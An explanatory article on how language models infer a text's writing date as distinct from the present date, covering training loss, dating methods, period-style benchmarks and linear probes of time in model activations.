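# Inferring when a text was written versus knowing the present date in language models

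## What are the dates in question, and what does next-token training involve?

A language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn to do this from text that people wrote over many decades, and the public uses them for months or years after this training ends. A model may have to work out when a particular text was written, and it may also have to work out the present date.

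Suppose that in December 2026 a user pastes a newspaper article into a conversation with Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic. The article appeared in July 2009, for the fortieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. The user has copied only the body, so the date at the top is missing.

### Four dates

A text's *subject date* is the date of the events or things it is about. For this article, that is July 1969, when the landing took place. Its *writing date*, when someone wrote or published it, is July 2009. A text can have several subject dates, and some can be later than its writing date. For example, an anniversary piece from 2009 might mention Sputnik in 1957 and NASA's plan at the time to return to the Moon by 2020.

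Researchers who build search tools for archives drew this distinction long before chatbots existed. In *It's High Time*, a survey of question answering about time, Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) call estimating when a text was written "document dating" and the period the text discusses its "focus time". Their examples are a 2013 article about the 2010 Academy Awards and a 2021 article about the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) describes a document dating method that cuts the timeline into short spans, builds a small statistical model of word use for each span, and assigns an undated text to the span whose vocabulary fits it best. One of its tests used short stories published between 1798 and 2008, which mention far fewer historical names than biographies do, so a program could not rely on the subject matter to find the date.

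The writing date also determines what time many ordinary words refer to. Piryani and colleagues point out that a reader has to interpret "today" or "next week" relative to the day of publication. If the Moon-landing article announces a ceremony "this week", the ceremony was in July 2009, and a reader who counted from the day of reading would place it seventeen years too late.

The other two dates concern the model and its use. The *training cutoff* is the date of the latest text in a model's training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model. These dates are less precise than they look. Anthropic reports both a cutoff for the training data and a "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. On its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, both fall in June 2026. Outsiders sometimes cannot determine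 even the month. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists the cutoff of OLMo-7B, a model with openly available training data, as "Feb/Mar 2023".

The last date is the *present date*, the calendar date when someone runs the model. Here it is a day in December 2026, about half a year after the cutoff. That interval is the *deployment lag*, and it grows daily until the developer retires the model. The lag can exceed a year. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, beside its newest models.

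In the Moon-landing case, the four dates are far apart and easy to distinguish, but in other cases they may not be. If the user had pasted a report from that morning's paper, the writing date would have been after the training cutoff and the same as the present date.

Why does skill at estimating a text's writing date not give a model the present date? And when might the two coincide?

### Tokens and the next-token loss

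Language models process text as *tokens*, which are whole words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. With Anthropic's current tokenizer, a million tokens come to roughly 555,000 words, so a word takes a little under two tokens on average. A tokenizer can also split a year. In the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues examined, the tokenizer splits "2002" into "200" and "2", so a model of this kind predicts the decade first and then the final digit.

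At each position in a text the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training compares them with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Averaged over a sequence of N tokens, in the form that *OPUS* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, sets out, it is

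L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, the expression after the bar stands for all the tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Take the words "Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface of the". If the model gives "Moon" a probability of 0.9 and "Moon" does come next, the loss at that position is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, but nobody expects that of real text, since most sentences could have gone on in more than one way.

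For this loss, the correct answer is whatever token the author wrote. If an article from 2009 calls someone the president, "president" is the right prediction there, regardless of later elections. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) explains that the loss is lowest when the model predicts each token in the proportion in which it follows the preceding string in the training data. A short string such as "In July" occurs many times, with many continuations. A string of several hundred tokens usually occurs once, so a model that has to predict texts outside its training data needs regularities that carry over from other texts, and clues to the writing date are among the useful ones.

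A model's *context* is the tokens it is given when it makes a prediction. During training, the context is the earlier part of the same sequence. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that at the start of a document the context is only a special marker meaning that a text begins, so the model has to predict the first real token from almost nothing. By the third paragraph of the Moon-landing article, the context includes names, spellings, a tone and perhaps a phrase like "forty years ago".

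However, sequences do not correspond one-to-one with documents. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* describes a common procedure in which software packs the training texts into sequences of equal length, 2,048 tokens in this case.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the method from Pythia, an earlier family of models, which joins short documents end to end in one piece and splits a long document across several. A newspaper article may therefore share its context with an unrelated recipe. If a long article gives its date only at the top, the later pieces don't include it.

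### Gradient updates and shuffling

Training begins with weights that are mostly random. The training software takes a small batch of sequences, computes the loss, and calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower that loss. This list of slopes is the *gradient*. The software then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and repeats. Each step is a *gradient update*. A model's knowledge of the world, including what it has learned about how language and events change over time, accumulates over a very long run of these updates.

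Developers normally present the texts in random order. In this *shuffled training*, a text's position in the run does not depend on its content or date. The 2009 article may come after a court ruling from 2025 and before a novel from 1890.

The reasoning behind the practice comes from statistics. Many results about learning from data assume that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). "Independent" means that the examples already drawn don't help predict the next one. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution, so a text from 2009 is as likely at the end of the run as at the beginning. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) explains that this assumption is attractive because it makes the gradient from each batch an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole collection and lets the standard mathematics of optimisation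 apply. LeDoux adds that researchers showed that random order is good enough for learning, but never showed that it is the best order.

The assumption applies to whole sequences, not to the tokens within them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* explains that the predictions within one text depend on one another, unlike in image classification, where each picture is a separate case. The model can use the opening of the Moon-landing article to predict much of its ending, but the recipe in the previous batch is no help.

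Real training runs fit the i.i.d. picture only roughly. A single shuffled pass through a finite collection is not quite independent sampling, because a text that has come up once does not come up again. Developers also change the data mixture during training, so the distribution shifts between stages. The OLMo 2 models were trained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on their successors, divides training into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer contexts.

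The order of training data also affects the weights somewhat, even when it is random. Training on batch A and then batch B produces slightly different weights from training on B and then A, because the first update changes where the second one starts. LeDoux estimates that such effects make up about 85 per cent of the size of the accumulated gradient in each pass through the data. When the data is shuffled, these effects point in different directions and largely cancel out. The mechanism is general, but the figure comes from a network learning modular arithmetic, so it does not indicate how large the effect is in a language model.

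*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) shows more directly how shuffling affects dated facts. Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 people and wrote a thousand short records about each, spread over the years 2000 to 2024, in which birthdays stay the same while jobs and cities change. They trained some small language models with each person's records in chronological order and others with all the records shuffled. The models trained in chronological order did best on the period that came last in training and poorly on the rest, while those trained on shuffled records did reasonably well across all the years. Both groups used the same records, so the difference came from the order alone. However, invented biographies are much tidier than the web, and the largest model had 682 million weights, which is small by current standards.

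### From base model to assistant

Next-token training produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What year is it?", it may continue with an answer, another question, or the next line of a story. Researchers have to word their tests accordingly. To get a year from base models, van Adrichem and colleagues supplied an unfinished text ending in "The year is", while they could give assistants an instruction.

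*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. The steps vary between developers. OLMo 2 7B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, went through three. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on example conversations. The second was preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The third was reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. The developers of OLMo 3 also released a variant that skips the example conversations and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. Post-training data can be more recent than the pretraining texts. Conversations written in 2026, for example, may contain remarks about 2026, which gives a model another source of clues about the current year.

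After training, the weights are *frozen*, which means that using the model does not change them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page states that each Claude model name refers to one fixed version and that an updated version gets a new name. The software around a model can change and slightly alter its behaviour, but a model run in December has the same weights as on its release day, so information about anything that has changed since then can only come from the context.

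A deployed assistant's context contains the conversation so far and any documents or search results added by the user or the software. It usually also contains a *system prompt*, which is text that the service's operator places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt is the obvious place for a date. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* page gave the current date as its example of the up-to-date information that the company's own apps supply this way. By late November, the page gave current models and products as the example instead, though the apps may still have supplied the date.

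A system prompt can also include news from after the model's training cutoff. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage about export controls from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. The passage describes events after the cutoff and says that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". The frozen weights contained nothing about those events, but a few sentences in the context let the model discuss them.

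Anthropic's published system prompts do not apply when developers use the model through its API. Developers can write their own system prompt or omit it. If a developer sends the Moon-landing article with no system prompt and no other text, the context contains an account of 1969 written in the language of 2009 and no statement that it is December 2026.

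## Why does predicting the next token reward working out when a text was written?

Suppose the Moon-landing article contains the words "This week the three astronauts met President". The next word would be "Nixon" in July 1969 and "Obama" in July 2009, when he received the crew at the White House on the anniversary. A model that can't infer the article's year has to divide its probability between the two names, so its loss is higher whichever one follows. Clues to the writing date reduce that loss, and probability theory gives the exact size of the reduction.

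### The writing date as a hidden variable

Let d stand for a possible writing date. The probability of the next token is a weighted average, or *mixture*, over all the dates on which someone could have written the text:

p(next | context) = Σ_d p(next | context, d) · p(d | context)

Here p(d | context) is the probability that the text comes from date d, given the text so far, and p(next | context, d) is the probability of the next token if the text comes from that date. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever goes on inside the network. A model that predicts perfectly has to output the left-hand side, which depends on how probable each date is.

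The lowest average loss that a predictor can reach with the information it has is the *conditional entropy* of the next token, written H. With only the context, no predictor can do better than H(next | context). If someone also supplied the date, the floor would drop to H(next | context, d). The gap between the two floors is the *conditional mutual information* between the next token and the date:

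I(next; d | context) = H(next | context) − H(next | context, d)

Learning when a text was written can barely reduce the loss after "Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface of the", because "Moon" is the likely continuation in any year. It can't reduce the loss at all if the context has already settled the date.

Suppose a text comes from one of two years, each equally likely, and the next word at some position must be one of two words. The first word has probability 0.8 in the first year and 0.2 in the second, so the other word has probability 0.2 in the first year and 0.8 in the second. The losses below are in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

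| What the model knows about the year | Probability it gives to the word that the likelier year favours | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| A calibrated 90% guess | 0.74 | 0.573 |
| The year itself | 0.80 | 0.500 |

A guess is *calibrated* if the years to which the model gives 90 per cent probability are correct 90 per cent of the time. The 0.74 comes from the mixture 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. Knowing the year reduces the average loss by 0.193 nats, which is the mutual information in this case, and the 90 per cent guess reduces it by 0.120 nats.

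Overconfidence cancels some of this reduction in loss. If the model treated its 90 per cent guess as certain, it would give the favoured word a probability of 0.80 and its average loss would be 0.584. If the clues were weaker and the guess was right only six times in ten, treating it as certain would raise the loss to 0.833, which is worse than having no idea of the year. Next-token training therefore favours spreading probability over possible dates according to the evidence, rather than committing to a single best guess.

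Most training texts have no date label, so the model has to use clues earlier in the text to reduce its prediction loss. To the extent that these clues help only by indicating the date, they can't reduce the loss more than the date itself would. A reduction of a fifth of a nat at one position is small, but the same clues help at every later position where the wording depends on the year.

A model can improve its predictions by inferring when a text was written without ever naming a date. Training changes the weights only through their effect on token probabilities, and a model that never outputs "2009" can still raise the probability of "Obama" and lower that of "Nixon" when the surrounding prose looks recent. It might do so with something like an internal estimate of the year, or with many separate associations between words. The loss alone can't distinguish between these, so researchers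 have used probes to investigate.

Zhao and Zhu derived the same quantity for their invented biographies. They compared the best possible prediction of a fact, such as a person's employer, with and without the year. The difference in loss is the conditional mutual information between the employer and the year, given the person. They then estimated it over runs of consecutive training records. In chronological order it was close to zero, because people seldom change jobs between consecutive records, so a model could do well by repeating the latest employer. In shuffled order, a record from 2003 can appear near one from 2019 that names a different employer, and the model needs the year to choose between them. Shuffling therefore makes the writing date more useful during training, but not the present date. Many of these records began with an explicit year, so the result concerns how useful a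 date is to a model rather than how well the model can infer one.

### What gives a text's date away

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found that only about 3.9 per cent of sentences in a large collection of news articles mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1 per cent mentioned the year the article appeared. To date the other sentences, a reader has to rely on other clues.

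Names of people and products are the most precise clues. An article that mentions the iPhone 3GS can't be from before 2009. But a name sets only the earliest possible date, since people keep mentioning old phones and past presidents for decades. Evidence for the latest possible date is weaker and comes mostly from what a text leaves out, such as later models missing from a survey of the smartphone market.

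Tense can supply the other limit. "NASA plans to return to the Moon by 2020" almost certainly comes from before 2020. The link between years and verb forms is strong enough that van Adrichem and colleagues used it as one of their measures of which year a model treats as current. Tense is much less useful when the years are deleted from a text, but it still helps beside a named event. "London will host the Olympics" suggests an earlier date than "London hosted the Olympics".

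Removing the dates from a text leaves its spelling intact. *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026) includes an eighteenth-century Portuguese passage with "annos", "hum" and "meyo", where a modern writer would put "anos", "um" and "meio". Ordinary vocabulary also remains, and it can help date a text even when no single word is out of place. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 1888 medical textbook that calls the stroke of the heart the "real cause" of blood flow. A present-day language model wrote "primary driver" in the same place. Both words existed in 1888, but the combination is rare before 1960.

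Web pages also contain clues outside the main text, such as a "Google+" sharing button, which points to the 2010s. These are less reliable, because the buttons and notices on a page can be newer than its text. If a program copied the Moon-landing article from a newspaper's site in 2018, it may also have copied a cookie notice from that year. Developers also remove much of this material before training.

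### Dating by word counts

Researchers used such clues to date texts long before large language models existed. In 2005, Franciska de Jong, Henning Rode and Djoerd Hiemstra dated Dutch newspaper articles published between 1999 and 2005. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes their work as pioneering. They ignored word order and scored each period by how much better its word counts explained an undated article's words than the counts for the whole collection did. They then matched the article to the period with the highest score.

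*Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* applied the idea to much longer stretches of history. In one of its versions, the score for a period d is

log p(d) + Σ_w log p(w | d)

where w runs over the words of the text. If a word is ten times as frequent in one decade as in another, each occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the first decade by ten. A word that never occurred in a period's training texts would rule that period out completely, so the method blends each period's frequencies with those of the whole collection.

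The sum is a crude estimate of p(d | context) from the mixture equation. The table of counts that these models use to date a text also gives the probability of every word in each period, so it supplies a crude estimate of p(next | context, d) for predicting the next word.

To remove explicit clues, the researchers deleted every expression of time that a date-recognition program could find, along with all numerals and the most common function words. Removing those function words takes out most of the evidence from tense. On the short stories from 1798 to 2008, the best versions still came within 19 years of the true publication date in half of the cases. Their mean error was 22.9 years, compared with 37 years for always guessing near the middle of the range. On the biographies, the most informative words were mainly unusual names and terms such as "teleplay" and "wavelength", while "goodness",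 "morality" and "lantern" were among the least informative.

The training texts behind that result were 224,476 Wikipedia biographies, all written in the first years of this century about people who lived between 3800 BC and 2010. The counts therefore reflected the subject date, because they recorded how recent writers describe each period. They still helped estimate when fiction was written because most authors fill their stories with the things around them. This method would probably misdate the Moon-landing article to around 1969, since words like "Apollo", "astronaut" and "Armstrong" appear in biographies of people who were active then. Dating the article correctly to 2009 requires giving more weight to the few phrases that treat the landing as past.

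Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, repeated the approach with neural networks instead of counts. They trained one small model on each of five periods between 1750 and 1940, with ten million tokens per period, and measured how well each predicted held-out text from all five. Every model did best on its own period, and its predictions got steadily worse for texts further away in either direction. In a sentence about a man met at Fort Wayne, the models of the earliest periods gave the word "station" a much lower probability than those trained on texts from the railway age did. These differences show how much worse a model's predictions get when it treats a text as older or newer than it is.

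### Training with the date attached

Training a separate model for each period wastes data, because most of English does not change from one year to the next. Dhingra and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained one model on all the years, with a label such as "year: 2014" on each text. They used news from 2010 to 2018 and T5, a Google model with about 740 million weights in the main version. T5 had to fill gaps where names and dates had been removed. It uses the text on both sides of a gap, so the task was not quite next-token prediction. For comparison, they also trained a second model on the same shuffled articles for the same number of steps, without the labels.

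The label helped a little. On held-out articles from 2010 to 2018, *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, fell from 11.68 to 11.33, a drop in loss of about 0.03 nats per token. On articles from 2019 and 2020, which neither model had seen in this training, perplexity fell from 14.37 to 13.58, a drop of nearly 0.06 nats. These drops in loss roughly measure the mutual information in the derivation above, which is how much a stated year adds to what the model can already get from the sentence. The stated year probably adds less for an average token in a long article, because these tests used single sentences, which offer few other clues to the date, and gaps chosen because they held names and dates.

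The effect was easier to see for particular facts. When completing a sentence about who chaired the Federal Reserve, the model with labels gave Jerome Powell for 2019, but the model without labels gave Janet Yellen, who had left the post in early 2018. Dhingra and colleagues attribute such errors to averaging, since a model trained on several correct answers without dates tends to give the name that was most prominent over the whole period. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year, which had a perplexity of 13.62 and did worse than the single model without labels. Each had only a ninth of the data, and this hurt performance more than the narrower range of dates helped.

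A label helps a model only if the model also gets it when in use. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes a test with artificial texts generated by formal grammars, in which some models were trained with labels describing the source of each text. These models had a substantially lower loss when they were given the labels at test time, but without them they did no better than models that had never seen a label. The labels were not dates, but the result probably applies to date labels too. When an article comes without its date, as the Moon-landing article did, a model trained with date labels still has to infer the date from clues in the text.

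### How well do language models date prose?

Raihan and Zampieri gave passages of 10, 50 and 100 tokens to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and four small open models, and asked which period each passage came from. The passages came from three collections: Portuguese texts sorted by century from the 1500s to the 1900s, British English texts from 1710 to 1920 sorted into three 70-year periods, and the archive of *The Spectator*, a British magazine. The models answered either with no examples or after seeing five. For comparison, they also trained a conventional classifier on weighted word counts. They reported F1 scores, which combine missed and false assignments and reach 1 for a perfect result.

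| Collection | Tokens | Word-count classifier | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Portuguese | 100 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| British English | 10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| British English | 100 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| *The Spectator* | 10 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| *The Spectator* | 100 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Longer passages helped, as expected if the evidence accumulates word by word. At ten tokens, the classifier beat GPT-4o on both English collections. At a hundred tokens, GPT-4o did about as well as the classifier or slightly better without any examples, and clearly better with five. The open models, with four to nine billion weights, scored only 0.26 to 0.36 at that length without examples, but 0.61 to 0.78 after further training on the task. All of these models date from around 2024, so their scores don't reliably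 show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

The larger problem is that a model can get the right period without working it out from the text. The sample prompt for British English in Raihan and Zampieri's paper is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and a model that recognises the book only has to recall when it was published. Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge that their passages may have been in the models' training data, which is quite likely for public collections of old books.

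Sometimes recall is all a researcher needs. Fittschen and colleagues asked language models for the publication dates of works in Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, so that they could sort their training texts into periods. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, did well enough on a hand-checked sample for them to use its answers. This is useful evidence about the model's knowledge of literary history, but it doesn't show whether the model can date an unfamiliar page.

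A tool that Underwood and colleagues built for their Chronologic benchmark gives a cleaner measurement. They trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that processes a whole passage at once, to estimate dates from 66,000 passages, with 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. No author appeared in both the training and the test passages, so the model could not date a test passage by recognising a writer from training. It outputs a probability for each of 36 ten-year bins between 1680 and 2040. In training, the target for a passage from 1883 was a bell curve centred on that year with a standard deviation of 15 years, so small errors were penalised less than large ones.

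On passages from 1831 to 1930, its error was 16.7 years. This measure compares the whole probability distribution with the true date. If a program put all its probability on a single year, the error would be the number of years between that year and the true date. The passages were at most 256 tokens long. This is good evidence that unfamiliar prose contains enough information to date it to within a couple of decades, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would extract as much without special training.

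Human performance is a poor benchmark for dating text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) note that human readers are not especially good at dating a short passage precisely, so they used a trained program as the judge.

There are informal signs that recent chatbots can date texts well. Underwood and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked it to find the two that came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It rejected one of the others as British and from roughly 1825 to 1835. Among other reasons, it cited the words "pelisse" for a garment still in fashion and "gros de Naples" for a silk still on sale. According to Underwood and colleagues, it diagnosed all four sentences correctly. One set of four sentences is weak evidence, and a model's account of its reasons may not describe how it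 reached the answer.

### Writing to a given date

Chronologic, from September 2026, tests the opposite direction, in which the model receives a date and has to produce suitable text. In terms of the mixture, this concerns p(next | context, d), the way wording depends on the date, rather than p(d | context). The benchmark's 866 questions are based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a setting, such as a religious periodical published in New York in 1903, and the model has to answer as a writer in that setting might have done. The researchers avoided famous books. To check for memorisation, they asked four models to restore obscure names deleted from passages in 16 of the books, and none got a name right in 240 attempts.

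The date predictor then estimates when each answer seems to have been written. Because it also makes mistakes on genuine texts, the researchers rank its error on each answer among its errors on genuine texts of similar date and length. A *date fidelity* of 100 means the answers as a group are indistinguishable from genuine texts on this measure.

| Model | Date fidelity (95% interval) | Average error |
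|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 19.6 (16.1–23.4) | 79.1 years too modern |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 (60.5–71.7) | 27.5 years too modern |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 (88.7–98.7) | 1.9 years too old |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 (86.7–98.0) | 6.6 years too modern |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 (94.5–100) | 4.0 years too modern |

In about two years, OpenAI's models went from sounding modern whatever the date to matching the requested period almost exactly. The differences among the last three models are within the margin of error. Their answers still don't pass for real ones. GPT-6 Astra scored only 23.7 out of 100 on a separate test of whether text sounds human, and Underwood and colleagues describe a tendency to overdo the period, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women.

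GPT-4o's low score probably reflects the habits of a modern assistant more than a lack of knowledge about older prose. If next-token training rewards working out the date, a model that has just read a page from 1913 should continue it in the style of 1913. In 2025, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. Their judge dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century, and giving the model twenty sample passages instead of one did not help. But when they trained a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on about two thousand passages with their real continuations, the apparent dates of its continuations came very close to those of the genuine ones. Two thousand passages can hardly teach a model the prose of the 1900s from nothing, so most of the knowledge was probably there from the original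 training.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Chronologic also found the problem in base models. For models with open weights, Chronologic compared the probabilities the model gave to the authentic answer and to several wrong ones, instead of asking it to write an answer. On questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence, Talkie 1930, a base model trained only on text from before 1930, preferred the authentic answer 39.5 per cent of the time. A Talkie model of the same size trained on web text did so 18.2 per cent of the time, and the base version of Qwen 3.5 did so 12.6 per cent of the time. Models trained mainly on recent text could do worse than chance because they gave modern phrasing a higher probability than the authentic answer, even when the question stated the year.

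One possible reason is that the question is itself a modern text. A document that begins by introducing a passage from a history of Argentina published in 1910 was very likely written recently by somebody discussing an old book. A model that has learned to date its context would treat 1910 as the date of the subject and predict modern English for much of what follows.

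## What do probes find about time inside language models, and which date is it?

The next-token loss doesn't show whether a model has something like an internal estimate of the year. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it makes its prediction.

### How a linear probe works

A large language model processes text in a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an updated list of numbers for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's *activations*. The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each one, while the largest computes 8,192.

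A *linear probe* is a formula that estimates some quantity, such as a year, from these activations. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, built one for the years in which historical figures died. They ran each person's name through a model and saved the activations on the last token of the name. With n names and d numbers per token, this gives a table A with n rows and d columns. The known death years form a list Y. They then found the weights W that minimise

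‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, with λ setting its strength. This method, *ridge regression*, has an exact solution, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in the names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one training name at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it. They then tested the probe on names not used in the fitting. The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

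The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true year, ŷᵢ the probe's estimate and ȳ the average of the true years. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average year scores 0. A probe can also do worse than that and score below zero. Because the errors are squared, an R² of 0.75 means that the typical error is half what it would be from always guessing the average.

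### Dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tested Pythia and Meta's Llama-2 base models on three sets of dates. The table gives R² for the Llama-2 models, using activations from 60 per cent of the way through the layers.

| What the model was given | Date to predict | Items | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of historical figures | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
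| Titles and creators of songs, films and books | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Larger models did better on all three, and the difference was greatest for headlines. If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, the scores would correspond to a typical error of about 2.1 years for the smallest model and 1.6 years for the largest. The Pythia models did worse than Llama-2, perhaps because their developers trained them on 300 billion tokens instead of two trillion.

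Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe did very little better than a linear one and sometimes did worse, which suggests that the dates lie along a roughly straight direction in the activations. Asking the model for the date in the prompt made little or no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. For headlines, the probe worked noticeably better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that models store a summary of the sentence at the full stop.

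A high R² could still be misleading. Suppose a model has a separate yes-or-no feature for each century and no sense of their order. A probe could weight each feature by the right year and appear to find a timeline, although the order came entirely from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one whole century of deaths, decade of releases or year of headlines out of the fitting. For each item, they measured the share of other items whose estimates were closer to its true date than its own estimate was. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the block raised the error from 0.115 to 0.119 for deaths, from 0.105 to 0.122 for releases and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. These small increases are evidence against the simplest case, in which each period has its own unordered feature. As Gurnee and Tegmark note, the results don't rule out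 overlapping features that cross the boundaries of centuries and decades.

Larger gaps reduce the probe's accuracy much more. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, divided the death years into five blocks with equal numbers of people and left out one block at a time. The R² for Llama-2 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.19. The probe apparently needs examples from nearby centuries to estimate a person's death year well.

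Barenholtz also repeated the death-year test using *word vectors* instead of a language model. These are fixed lists of numbers that record which other words tend to occur near a given word. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Carl Sagan from other people called Carl, reached 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2 7B on the same people. This comparison favours the article vectors, because each one is already tied to the right person, while the language model has to identify the person from the name.

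Most of this accuracy comes from getting the century right. In this dataset, knowing each person's century would give an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within a century, the correlation between Llama-2 7B's estimates and the true years was only 0.12, and its median error was 95 years. A name's association with "parchment" or "telegraph" can be enough to place it in the right century, without anything as precise as a timeline. This objection can't apply to the headlines, which all come from eleven years, but Barenholtz did not test them.

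### Does the model use the date?

Gurnee and Tegmark caution that a model may not use the information a probe can read. The probe might combine simpler features that the model uses for something else. So Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single *neurons*, units that each output one number, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. The output of one such neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2 7B, correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

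They then forced the neuron to different values while the model processed a prompt that named a famous work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next token was the decade. This changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also set another time neuron to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text. The loss rose most in passages such as "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album", where the next word begins an album title. At that position it rose by about 2.25 nats, which means the probability of the correct word fell to roughly a tenth of what it had been. This is good evidence that the model uses some information about dates to predict words, at least for popular music.

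Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* how large the gap can be between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model uses. They fitted probes to Llama-2 7B for the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. To test a probe, they replaced the part of one person's activations that lay along the probe's direction with the same part from another person's. For example, they might replace this part for someone born in the 1920s with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the 1980s.

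A probe without the ridge penalty estimated birth years most accurately when tested on the people it was fitted to. But swapping along its direction left the error relative to the second person's decade at 13.7 squared decades, the same as with no swap. A probe with a strong ridge penalty gave less accurate estimates, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1. A direction optimised for the swap itself cut it to 6.4.

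The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each main direction in which the activations vary, the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that direction and the year, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, and n is the number of examples. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, σ² is tiny, and without the penalty even a chance correlation gets an enormous weight. The penalty puts a floor under the denominator. Gurnee and Tegmark did use ridge regression, but they chose its strength to predict dates well, which doesn't guarantee a direction that the model uses. Their experiments on neurons are therefore better evidence of use than their R² values. Some evidence of use also comes from OLMo 2, in which van Adrichem and colleagues found a one-dimensional subspace connecting years to verb tense.

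### Which date do the labels record?

A probe estimates whatever date its labels record. Death years are dates from the lives of the people a text is about, rather than dates when the text was written. Cleopatra's label is 30 BC in any text that names her, even though people have written about her in every period since antiquity.

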